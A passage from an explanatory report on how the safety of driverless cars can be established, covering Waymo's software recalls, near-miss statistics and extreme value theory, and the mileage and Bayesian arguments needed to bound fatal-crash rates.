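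Similar failures don't prove that the same fault survived, however. The June repair may have worked for some arrangements of cones and not others. A later release could have introduced a regression, as happened with the school buses. The November recall also includes Waymo's sixth-generation system, while the June recall covered only the fifth, so some of the later events may have involved cars outside the June recall. Telling these explanations apart would require a root-cause analysis like the one Waymo did for the school buses, with the software version and cause of each event.

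The distinction made little difference to the people working on the road. The California DMV acted on the repeated behaviour without waiting for a diagnosis. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents further failures there, but it also stops Waymo from collecting new evidence of how its driverless fleet handles freeway roadworks. Waymo will have to test the eventual repair by other means before the cars can return to freeways.

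### Police hand signals

The other November recall came from a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal reports that the car followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. If so, the car probably recognised the signal correctly but stopped treating it as in force once the officer was out of view.

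This fault is similar to the stop-sign example, but harder to find by testing recognition alone. The software would pass a test that showed it a picture of an officer's raised hand. It fails only if somebody or something moves in front of the officer while the car is waiting, so engineers need a scenario that unfolds over several seconds to expose it. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

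### How long did the faults take to find?

The table gives the latest date by which each fault must have been present, because only the school-bus fault has a known introduction date.

| Recall | Fault present by | First known failure | Evidence that brought it to light | Time from first known failure to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | December 2022 | 4 December 2022 | Collisions, which Waymo says its own safety processes had identified | Just over two years |
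| School buses | 20 August 2025, when Waymo released it | 22 September 2025 | Field monitoring and a rising rate of events; separately, a media report | Eight weeks, but violations continued |
| Flooded roads | April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | One event involving an empty car | Restricted the same day; repair unfinished on 6 May |
| Freeway construction | April 2026 | 11 April 2026 | Thirteen events in two areas | Eleven weeks, but similar failures returned |
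| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | 1 October 2026 | Eleven events | No repair when Waymo filed the recall in November |
| Police hand signals | November 2026 | A collision before 6 November 2026 | The collision | Repair complete on 6 November |

The school-bus release is the only one for which the table shows the delay before the first known failure, which was 33 days. That figure is uncertain because Waymo identified the failure by looking back after it understood the fault, and its monitoring may have missed an earlier one. The car could also have had the fault for weeks without meeting a school bus in circumstances that triggered it.

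Rare faults appear sooner in a large fleet, as with Adams's mainframes, but more failures also occur while engineers work on the repair. The decision to restrict the cars is therefore at least as important as the speed of the repair. Waymo began keeping its cars away from likely floods within hours. Its school-bus chronology lists no similar restriction, and citations continued for two weeks after engineers had decided on a repair. The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop driving while students were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether Waymo had done so and whether it had developed a software fix. Waymo had finished installing the fix a week earlier.

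It is also unclear whether automated log review found any of these faults before people did, because "field monitoring" could mean an automated filter, a remote worker or a person reading reports. NHTSA asked Waymo in an information request how it first learned of each school-bus incident and which internal process identified it. Published answers to the same question for every recall would show which methods found the faults.

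### What recall records leave out

All six faults escaped the checks that Waymo carried out before putting the software on public roads. The public record can't show how often those checks succeed, because a fault they catch never causes a failure in service and rarely appears in a public document.

Suppose two companies have each filed eight recalls, one for each serious fault they missed before release. The first company's developers introduced 1,000 serious faults and caught 992 (99.2%) before release, while the second company's introduced 16 and caught eight (50%). Their recall records look the same because recalls don't include the faults caught before release, and that number is needed to calculate the share caught early.

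The recall record also leaves out some faults that escaped testing. A company files a recall only after deciding that a defect affects safety, and a fault that has caused no noticeable failure won't prompt that decision. Outside attention probably matters too. The regulator was already investigating the gate and school bus problems when Waymo filed those recalls, and cameras on the buses made violations unusually easy to document. A fault that makes cars drive slightly too close to cyclists could cause many near misses without producing evidence as clear as a photograph of a car beside an extended stop arm.

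Recent recalls also make detection look faster than it is. If one fault introduced in August 2026 takes a month to appear and another takes two years, only the first can be in the record by that December. An average delay calculated then for the year's releases will leave out the slow fault, and the average will rise as slower faults are found.

Comparing companies by their number of recalls has similar problems. A company may have more recalls because its software is worse, because its cars drive further, or because it looks harder for faults and reports them more readily. Dividing by mileage corrects only for the distance driven. For a fairer comparison, companies would have to publish how many serious faults they found at each stage of testing, using the same definition of a serious fault and the same rules for grouping related failures.

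## What can near misses say about crashes?

A fault that has so far caused only near misses is unlikely to lead to a recall, but it may have left plenty of evidence in the fleet's logs. Fatal accidents may happen less than once in 100 million kilometres of human driving, as Åsljung notes in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2022). A trial of 100,000 kilometres will therefore almost certainly record none, even if the car is ten times as dangerous as a human driver. The same trial could easily record a couple of hundred times when the car had to brake hard.

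The simplest way to use near misses is to count them and assume that a fixed share turn into crashes, but that share may differ between a person and a machine, or between two versions of the same software. *Extreme Value Analysis*, a chapter in a report from the US National Academies, describes an alternative that uses the size of each safety margin, so a car that stopped with ten centimetres to spare provides different evidence from one that had two metres.

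### Time to collision and required deceleration

Time to collision is how long two road users have before they collide if neither changes speed or direction. Required deceleration is how hard a car must brake to avoid the collision.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) comes up behind a van travelling at 10. When the gap is 30 metres, the car is closing it at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is three seconds. To avoid the van by braking alone, the car must lose that 10 metres per second before the gap closes. With a closing speed of $v$ and a gap of $d$, this requires a deceleration of

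$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 30} \approx 1.7 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

which is gentle braking. If the car waits until the gap is 10 metres, the time to collision is one second and the required deceleration is 5 m/s², which would alarm the passengers.

The Brake Threat Number is the required deceleration divided by the maximum the brakes can deliver. If that maximum is 8 m/s², the number is 0.21 at 30 metres and 0.63 at 10 metres. It reaches 1 at 6.25 metres, when the car can no longer avoid the van by braking, although the time to collision is still 0.6 seconds.

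The same time to collision can mean very different levels of danger. When a car is closing at 4 m/s, a time to collision of one second means a gap of 4 metres and requires only 2 m/s² of braking. At 20 m/s, the gap is 20 metres and the braking required is 10 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver.

Both measures depend on an assumption about what the other vehicle will do. In Åsljung's simulations of vehicles cutting in, a Brake Threat Number that assumed constant acceleration produced four times as many failures as one calculated afterwards from what the vehicles actually did.

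### Extreme value theory

Engineers who design sea walls have a similar problem. They may have ten years of sea-level records and need a wall that will last for 100, as Åsljung explains in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (2017). Extreme value theory lets them use the highest levels on record to estimate how often the sea will rise higher still. For a car, the method has four steps:

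1. Choose a measure of closeness to a collision, with a definite value at which the collision happens or becomes unavoidable. For the Brake Threat Number, that value is 1.
2. Take the worst value from each encounter and keep only those above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the values that remain. This is a family of curves that describes how quickly larger values become rarer.
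4. Extend the fitted curve to the collision boundary and read off how often the car should reach it.

The choice of curve is mathematically justified because, under fairly broad conditions, values above a high enough threshold tend towards a generalised Pareto distribution, much as averages of many independent measurements tend towards a normal distribution.

If $r_u$ is the number of encounters above the threshold $u$ per kilometre, and $c$ is the collision boundary, the estimated number of collisions per kilometre is

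$$r_u\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{c-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ describes how far the values typically lie above the threshold. The shape $\xi$ describes the far end of the curve. A positive shape means that very large values are relatively common, and a negative one means that the values have an upper limit. When the shape is zero, the formula becomes $r_u e^{-(c-u)/\sigma}$.

In a hypothetical trial of 100,000 kilometres, 200 encounters exceed a Brake Threat Number of 0.5, and the fitted scale is 0.05. The table shows the estimated collision rate for five values of the shape parameter.

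| Shape | Share of the encounters above 0.5 that reach 1 | Estimated collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 in 1,024 | One per 512,000 km |
| 0.05 | 1 in 3,325 | One per 1.7 million km |
| 0 | 1 in 22,026 | One per 11 million km |
| −0.05 | 1 in 1,048,576 | One per 524 million km |
| −0.10 | None | Never |

With 200 encounters, the standard error of the shape is about 0.07, so a 95% confidence interval centred on zero would run from about −0.14 to 0.14, and the trial could not rule out any row of the table. In a real fit, the scale would change along with the shape, which would narrow the range somewhat, but an estimate of one collision per 11 million kilometres would still be extremely uncertain. Halving the standard error would take four times as many encounters.

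If the threshold is too low, the fit includes ordinary driving, which may follow a different pattern from dangerous driving, but if it is too high, few values remain and the estimate becomes unstable. Analysts usually try a series of thresholds and choose the lowest one above which the fitted shape stays roughly constant. Åsljung says this choice can be difficult in practice and often relies on experience.

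### Tests on human driving

The most direct test of estimating crash rates from near misses uses human drivers, because accident statistics show how often they crash. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung and Nilsson estimated the rate of rear-end collisions from 250,000 kilometres of driving, compared it with those statistics, and judged the estimates "reasonable".

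But the answer depended on how they fitted the curve. When they used only a few of the most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly safer than average. Åsljung attributes this to the drivers being trained test drivers, which is plausible. However, a company testing a new automated car would have no accident statistics for it, so it couldn't judge in the same way which fit to believe.

The choice of measure also mattered. On a small part of the driving data, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson got more robust results by measuring closeness to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable than by measuring closeness to the collision itself. With the full 250,000 kilometres of data, Åsljung and Fredriksson also found, in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, that the choice of measure significantly affected the conclusions. These studies covered only rear-end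 collisions, and Åsljung's 2017 thesis lists the effect of sensor errors and the use of automated vehicles as questions still to investigate.

Later studies have applied the method to automated functions. Morando, in *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, compared human driving with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The estimated risk was higher with adaptive cruise control because the human drivers had been unusually cautious. A company could therefore make its car look better or worse by choosing different human drivers for the comparison.

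*Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brake Threat Number on field data from Volvo cars to estimate the average time between failures, with confidence intervals. These intervals show how much the estimate might vary with a different sample of driving, but they don't account for the possibility that crashes and near misses have different causes.

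*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a review funded by the automotive supplier Continental, covers ways to reduce the amount of test driving. The researchers found that extreme value analysis needed far less driving than conventional statistical tests, and they count it among the approaches most worth developing. However, they found no established rules for choosing the measure, and could not say in general whether a given system's data would meet the theory's mathematical conditions. They judged that none of the approaches could fully replace driving in real traffic.

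### The model fitted to Waymo's sensor data

*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (Anis, Li and colleagues, 2024) used sensor recordings from Waymo's cars at six sites in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Many of the near misses were between human-driven vehicles that a Waymo car happened to record, so the results describe the traffic at those sites and cannot be read as a crash rate for Waymo's software.

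Each recording lasted only 20 seconds. Anis and colleagues took the shortest time to collision for each pair of vehicles on a collision course and got 422 values below about three seconds. They fitted a related family of curves, designed for the worst value in each group of measurements instead of values above a threshold. Their model was hierarchical, so each site had its own parameters, estimated partly from data for the other site in the same city. The curve could also change with the vehicles' speed and acceleration.

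The model was tested by fitting it to part of the data and comparing its predictions with the observed near misses. The table lists the Los Angeles site with the most near misses separately and adds together the figures for the other five sites.

| Time to collision | Busiest Los Angeles site: predicted | Observed | Other five sites: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 s | 1.9 | 2 | 6.9 | 4 |
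| Under 0.5 s | 5.6 | 6 | 16.8 | 9 |
| Under 0.7 s | 16.7 | 23 | 32.3 | 15 |
| Under 0.9 s | 29.8 | 34 | 53.5 | 42 |

The model predicted too few near misses at the Los Angeles site and too many across the other five. Over all six sites, it overestimated near misses under 0.9 seconds by 10% and those under 0.5 seconds by 49%. The error seems to grow as near misses get closer to a collision, where the model has to extrapolate, but there were too few of the closest ones to measure it precisely.

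The dataset is anonymous, so Anis and colleagues had no crash records to compare with their estimates. They could test how well some near misses predict others, but not how well near misses predict crashes.

The shape parameter was also unstable. For the two Phoenix sites together, it was −0.55 in the simplest version of the model and 0.015 once the curve could vary with speed and acceleration. Some change is expected, because speed and acceleration explain part of the spread. But in the earlier example, a change of only 0.1 moved the collision rate from one per 11 million kilometres to one per 512,000 kilometres.

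Some of the recorded near misses may have been ordinary driving, because the model treated each vehicle as a circle. A circle that encloses a car 4.8 metres long and 2.1 metres wide is 5.2 metres across, so two such cars passing each other in lanes 3.5 metres apart would count as colliding. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025), a follow-up study of a road in Miami, replaced the circles with rectangles. It also added near misses with kerbs and central reservations, since many serious crashes involve a vehicle leaving the road.

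### When no near miss comes first

Extrapolation assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. This makes sense for a car that brakes late. If it often brakes half a second late and occasionally a full second late, it will probably brake two seconds late once in a while, and the near misses show how quickly delays become rarer as they get longer.

Extrapolating from near misses makes much less sense for a hazard that the car doesn't detect at all. Suppose the car in the earlier example has a second fault that makes it overlook a stopped lorry and drive into it once every 2 million kilometres. Late braking causes another collision every 11 million kilometres, so the true rate is one collision per 1.7 million kilometres. A trial of 100,000 kilometres has a 95% chance of never triggering the second fault. The near misses would then look the same as if that fault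 did not exist, and even a perfect fit would give one collision per 11 million kilometres. More near misses from late braking would only make this wrong estimate look more precise.

The car may also come close to a collision without the log showing it. If the software never detects a pedestrian, that pedestrian won't be in the object list. A Brake Threat Number calculated from the list will stay at zero even if the car passes half a metre from the person.

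Several faults behind Waymo's recalls would be hard to find with near-miss measures such as time to collision. A car can drive past a school bus's extended stop arm without coming near another road user, and driving into floodwater doesn't reduce the time to collision with anything.

Safety drivers who take over early prevent the highest Brake Threat Numbers, which influence the estimate most. An analyst who fits a curve to the remaining data could conclude that the car rarely gets close to a collision, when it was the driver who kept it from getting closer.

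Tracking errors can have the opposite effect. If the true gap is 10 metres and the closing speed is 10 metres per second, overestimating that speed by 1 metre per second raises the Brake Threat Number from 0.63 to 0.76. Such errors tend to be more common among the highest values, because a large error can make an ordinary encounter look like a near miss. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* that a perception system can do well on standard detection tests and still produce tracks too unstable for this kind of analysis. They also conclude that no single near-miss measure is valid in every situation.

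### Can better measures solve this?

Researchers who favour the method accept that the measure has to suit the failure. Åsljung argues that the measure should rise above zero before every type of potential failure, whatever the cause, and that this may require several measures.

Measurements of objects that the car overlooks have to come from a source other than its live perception. Åsljung suggests using a dependable reference sensor to check for missed detections. Developers could also reprocess the recordings with slower, more accurate software and recalculate the near misses from the corrected tracks. This would reveal the pedestrian whom the car passed at half a metre, but it would not help with the stopped lorry if no encounter in the trial triggered the fault.

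Another approach is to measure how close the software came to making a mistake. Betschinske and colleagues describe proposals to do this for automatic emergency braking, which can cause a crash if it brakes for no reason. The analyst measures how close the system came to braking unnecessarily and extrapolates to estimate how often it will do so.

A developer could study late detection in a similar way, by recording how far away each pedestrian was when the software first detected them. If it detects most of them at 60 metres but a few at only 20, those few cases can help estimate how often it will detect one too late. This requires data from inside the software, which outsiders can't get by watching the car. The method also works only if detection gets worse gradually. Software that has never learned to recognise a particular object may fail to detect it at any distance, even if it detects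 similar objects at 60 metres.

Near misses may be more useful as an alarm after release than as proof of safety before it. Åsljung simulated a fleet monitor that halts a system when the crash rate estimated from its near misses is too high. The monitor stopped unsafe systems much sooner than one that waited for actual failures. An unnecessary halt interrupts some of the company's service, whereas a wrongly reassuring estimate could put people in danger. But the monitor would not react to a fault that causes crashes without near misses.

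Large driverless fleets now make it possible to compare some predictions with real collisions. Alozi and Hussein (2022), in *Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions*, used extreme value theory to predict 2.3 to 3.7 collisions with pedestrians per million kilometres driven by autonomous vehicles. Schwall and colleagues analysed roughly 6.2 million miles of Waymo driving around Phoenix, which at that rate would have included 23 to 37 such collisions. They found three contacts with pedestrians or cyclists, two of them only in simulation. The comparison is rough, because Phoenix may have fewer pedestrians than the places the prediction was based on, but a difference of that size is a good reason to check such estimates before relying on them.

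By the time a fleet has had enough collisions to check properly whether a near-miss measure predicts them, its operator can estimate their rate directly. The check is still useful because a measure that predicted them correctly could help to assess the next version of the software before it has driven as far. The operator would have to assume that the new version fails in much the same way as the old one.

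## What failure rate can trial mileage support?

An operator that estimates the rate of the most severe crashes directly, instead of extrapolating from near misses, may have none to count. It then has to work out which failure rates a count of zero rules out.

### The bound from failure-free driving

Suppose a car has the same small chance $F$ of a failure in every mile, and what happens in one mile has no effect on the next. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a failure is $(1-F)^n$. If this chance is below 5% for some value of $F$, a clean record would be surprising at that rate, so the analyst rules it out. The highest rate that remains is given by

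$$(1-F)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad F \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3 million miles without a failure, an operator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one per million miles. The 95% means that a car with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a failure, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

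*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this formula to the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars are no worse on that measure.

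Even a car five times as safe as the average human driver would have a 45% chance of failing this test by being involved in at least one death over 275 million miles.

A clean record also gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, and measuring the rate itself requires some failures. With $x$ failures, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 failures. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths, which would take Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars 400 years. A car ten times as safe would need 88 billion miles, because deaths would occur a tenth as often.

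Showing that autonomous cars are slightly safer than human drivers also takes a very long time. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would be involved in about 54 deaths, and cars that were 20% safer would be involved in about 43. By Kalra and Paddock's method, that difference is barely large enough to distinguish from chance.

### What Waymo's mileage can support

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive this far before releasing their cars. Google's test fleet had 55 cars at the time and had covered about 1.3 million miles. At Waymo's recent pace of about 4 million miles a week, 275 million miles would take about 16 months and 8.8 billion miles would take 42 years. But Waymo reached that pace by carrying the public, so most of the evidence came too late to inform the decision to release the cars.

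Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths at the national rate. A record with no deaths over those miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's test. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two to 578 million. If Waymo kept up the same pace after June, its total would have reached roughly 350 million miles by late November. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries in its published comparisons, and acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

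The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi. It covers country roads and freeways, and it includes motorcycles, whose death rate Kalra and Paddock put at about 20 times the overall rate. Waymo instead compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's figures imply about 183 crashes with a reported injury, compared with roughly 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance. The margin of error on the 183 is about 15%, far smaller than the difference. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the figures imply about three, compared with 58 for human drivers. A count of three could arise by chance from an underlying average as low as one or as high as eight, so Waymo's rate is very uncertain, but it is still clearly far below the human one.

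Results for single cities need more careful interpretation. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in each of Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but the three figures are based on very different amounts of evidence.

| City | Driverless miles | Crashes expected with human drivers | Crashes with Waymo | Chance that human drivers would also have had none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
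| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 | About 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 | About 15% |

An outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, supports the general result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, and reports 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The researchers had to judge which minor crashes a person would have reported to the police, and they relied on mileage that Waymo volunteered. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

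Mileage is also better evidence for some risks than for others. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate per mile, so a claim about the risk to passengers has to rest on the miles driven with passengers. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that inflated an airbag were also down by 82%. Empty seats therefore probably explain only a small part of the difference in injury rates.

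### When the car and the roads keep changing

All these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging car on unchanging roads. Zhao, Salako and colleagues make the same simplification in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), but call it a first approximation. They suggest that it may hold if a simple backup system prevents most accidents, because changes to the main software would then have little effect on the overall rate.

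Waymo's comparisons pool every software release since its driverless service began. The company argues that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that the latest miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown fast. Both points are true, but a passenger rides with the current release. Suppose each release stays on the road for six weeks and covers 24 million miles. Even with no deaths, that record would rule out only death rates above 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate. The same mileage gives much stronger evidence about injuries. At Waymo's usual rate, a release would have about 16 injury crashes in that distance, so 32 would be a clear warning.

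A fleet's crash rate can change with where the cars drive, even when the software stays the same. Human drivers have about four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so a company that moved its cars from San Francisco to Phoenix could see its crash rate fall. Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for location, which removes much of this effect from the comparison, but it lacks the data to adjust for time of day.

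### Several failures from one fault

The bound also assumes that failures are independent, but a shared fault can cause several in a day, as happened when seven Waymo cars drove into freeway construction lanes in May 2026.

Failures that come in groups weaken the bound even for a fleet with no recorded failures. Suppose each triggering situation causes an average of seven failures. If the fleet has driven $n$ miles without a failure, it has met no triggering situation, so those situations occur at a rate of at most $3/n$ and the limit on the failure rate is $21/n$. To claim no more than one failure per million miles, the operator needs 21 million failure-free miles instead of 3 million.

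Grouping also makes a measured rate less certain. Fourteen independent failures in 10 million miles give a 95% range of about 0.8 to 2.3 failures per million miles. If the fourteen came from two situations that each made seven cars fail, the operator has seen only two independent events, and the range widens to about 0.2 to 5.1.

Miles without failures can also be too alike. A thousand cars driving through Phoenix in the same dry week cover a lot of ground, but all in the same weather. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how much confidence an assessor can have when the tests may not be independent. It concludes that a record with some failures can allow confidence in a bound to grow towards certainty. A perfect record could mean either that the car is safe or that its miles were too similar to expose a problem, and a few scattered failures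 may help distinguish between these explanations.

### Littlewood and Strigini's limit

In 1993, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the general limits of testing in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered systems such as aircraft flight controls, with a target of about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the formula above, showing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night.

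Their argument can also start from the question of how long a clean record is likely to continue. Suppose an engineer initially considers every failure rate equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $s$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

When $s$ equals $t$, the chance is one half, so a year without a failure gives only even odds of another. To be 95% sure of getting through the next year, the engineer would need 19 failure-free years first.

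Littlewood and Strigini accepted that a flight-control system may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but argued that nobody can establish this by testing alone. They also doubted that adding other evidence, including good development practice and experience with similar systems, would be enough.

The same limit applies to cars with ambitious safety targets. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues suggest that a driverless car might aim for one fatal event per 10 billion miles. Showing this would take 30 billion miles without a fatal event, or about 144 years for Waymo's fleet at its present pace. A larger fleet would cover that distance sooner, but its software would be unlikely to stay the same for even one year.

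### Starting from what engineers already know

The failure-free bound leaves out what engineers learned before the trial, but Bayesian statistics lets them include it. They begin with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it with the trial results. In practice, nobody knows enough to assign a probability to every rate, so analysts fill the gaps with assumptions. When a trial has few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the answer.

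In conservative Bayesian inference, analysts state only the beliefs they can defend. Of the priors consistent with those beliefs, they then use the one that gives the least favourable result.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a company is 90% confident before the trial that its car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver, but knows nothing more about the car's safety. It wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human. The least favourable assumption is that the remaining 10% probability belongs to a car only just worse than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one.

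Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence of 90%, $\epsilon$ the rate for the very safe car and $p$ the human rate. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Over 69 million miles, the very safe car has a 99.3% chance of a clean record, and the slightly dangerous one has a 47% chance. The confidence is therefore

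$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.993}{0.9 \times 0.993 + 0.1 \times 0.47} \approx 0.95.$$

The company needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million. The table gives the distance for other starting beliefs, calculated with the same formula.

| Confidence before the trial that the car is 100 times as safe | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
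| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

### Does the prior carry the result?

The obvious objection, shown in the last row of the table, is that the result depends heavily on how confident the company was before driving. A company that is already 95% confident doesn't have to drive at all, and one that is 90% confident starts with most of the confidence it needs. The method makes cautious assumptions about everything the company leaves unstated, but it doesn't test the stated confidence. If the company that stated 90% should have been only 50% confident, its 69 million clean miles justify a confidence of 68%, not 95%.

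Such a strong belief also seems hard for a company to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest building a simple safety system that doesn't use machine learning and can bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers could verify it by conventional methods, then check how often similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. This would work best for faults that the simple system can detect. If the car's sensors never pick up a pedestrian, for example, the safety system may not stop the car. In an earlier paper, Zhao and colleagues called the question of how to support strong enough prior beliefs "an unsolved problem".

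The best reply is that other Bayesian methods also need a prior, which analysts often leave unstated. They sometimes treat every failure rate as equally likely, which gives almost exactly the same 275 million miles as Kalra and Paddock's formula. This seemingly neutral prior treats one death every two miles as just as likely as one every billion miles, which no engineer believes of a car about to go on the road. Conservative Bayesian inference at least makes the important assumption explicit, so a regulator can challenge it.

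A company that starts by claiming its cars are nearly perfect also has to drive many more miles after a death. Zhao and colleagues extend the formula to records with failures, assuming that no car can do better than one death per million billion miles. With the same 90% starting belief, one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is large because the starting belief allows for a car so safe that a death would be almost impossible, and a death is strong evidence against that. Kalra and Paddock's approach, which uses no starting belief, would require only about 435 million miles after one death.

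### Carrying evidence over to a new version or city

Zhao and colleagues use the same approach to work out how much an old record counts after a software update or a move to another city. Suppose the company in the example has driven its 69 million miles without a death in one city. If it is certain that the car will be no more dangerous in a second city, it needs no further miles there. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles there without a death, and if it is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in the first city.

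The company could apparently get a better figure than that last one by ignoring the first city, which seems absurd. The difference comes from what it is willing to assume. It was 90% confident that the car was 100 times as safe as a human in the first city. For the second city, it claims only an 80% chance that the car is no worse than before, which leaves a 20% chance that it is worse by an unknown amount.

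Driving further in the first city can't remove this doubt, and may eventually make it harder to resolve. A longer record there makes it less likely that the car is dangerous in both cities, but a car that is safe in the first and dangerous in the second fits that record however long it gets. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting to 200 from the new one raised confidence from 84.4% to only 89.9%, where it levelled off.

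The same calculation applies to software updates. A company that wants to count miles driven on older software needs good evidence that the new version is no worse, for example from regression tests in simulation. Even a company with a long record can be wrong about this, as Waymo was with its August 2025 release, which made cars pull away from stopped school buses too early.

### Extrapolating from a trend

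Unlike the constant-rate formula, software reliability growth models assume that the failure rate changes as engineers repair faults. Each failure leads to a repair, so the gaps between failures should tend to get longer. The models fit a curve to the gaps so far and use it to predict the next gap.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, tried this on 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports from California, which contained 528 events. The reports gave only monthly totals, so they placed the events at random within each month and checked whether the placement affected the results. They used software with eight growth models. After each event, every model predicted the median distance to the next disengagement.

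The models disagreed, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Goel-Okumoto, for example, was too optimistic, while Musa-Okumoto was the least biased. The researchers then adjusted each model according to its past errors. If more than half of the actual gaps were shorter than a model's predicted median, for instance, the adjustment shortened its later predictions. This removed most of the bias from most models and brought their predictions closer together. The best estimate of the median gap at the end of the data was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

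The models were therefore useful for predicting disengagements, which helps a company plan its tests. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses California's data for this purpose. A plan sets the number of cars, the length of the test and the number of disengagements allowed. The planner then weighs the chance of passing an unreliable car against the chance of failing a reliable one. If the failure rate is constant, ten cars driving for a year provide the same evidence as 120 cars driving for a month. But if engineers keep improving the software, the two tests measure different things, because the ten cars end the year with better software than they started with.

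Predicting disengagements doesn't help much in predicting deaths, which are thousands of times rarer. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues also warned that the disengagement rate can fall for reasons other than the car becoming safer. As a car improves, its safety driver may trust it more, pay less attention, and more often fail to take over when they should. A company that wants a better figure can also discourage unnecessary takeovers.

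A growth model also can't detect that the latest update has made the car worse until the car fails. A model fitted to 528 past events might predict another 7,500 trouble-free miles for a release with a serious new fault. Risk can fall on average over many updates even though some of them raise it, and passengers are exposed to the risk of whichever update their car is running.

### Releasing in stages

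A company that can't show its cars are safe enough before release can start with a few and add more as the evidence grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out when this is statistically justified. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes their method, "confidence bootstrapping", which uses conservative Bayesian inference to predict the chance of getting through a limited period ahead without a failure. This is easier than proving a very low failure rate for all time.

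A simplified example shows why it helps. Suppose a company is 90% confident that its car has no fault that could cause a fatal crash. If the car does have one, it causes a fatal crash at an unknown rate $q$ per mile. After $n$ miles without such a crash, the chance of another $m$ miles without one is at least

$$\min_q \frac{0.9 + 0.1(1-q)^{n+m}}{0.9 + 0.1(1-q)^n}.$$

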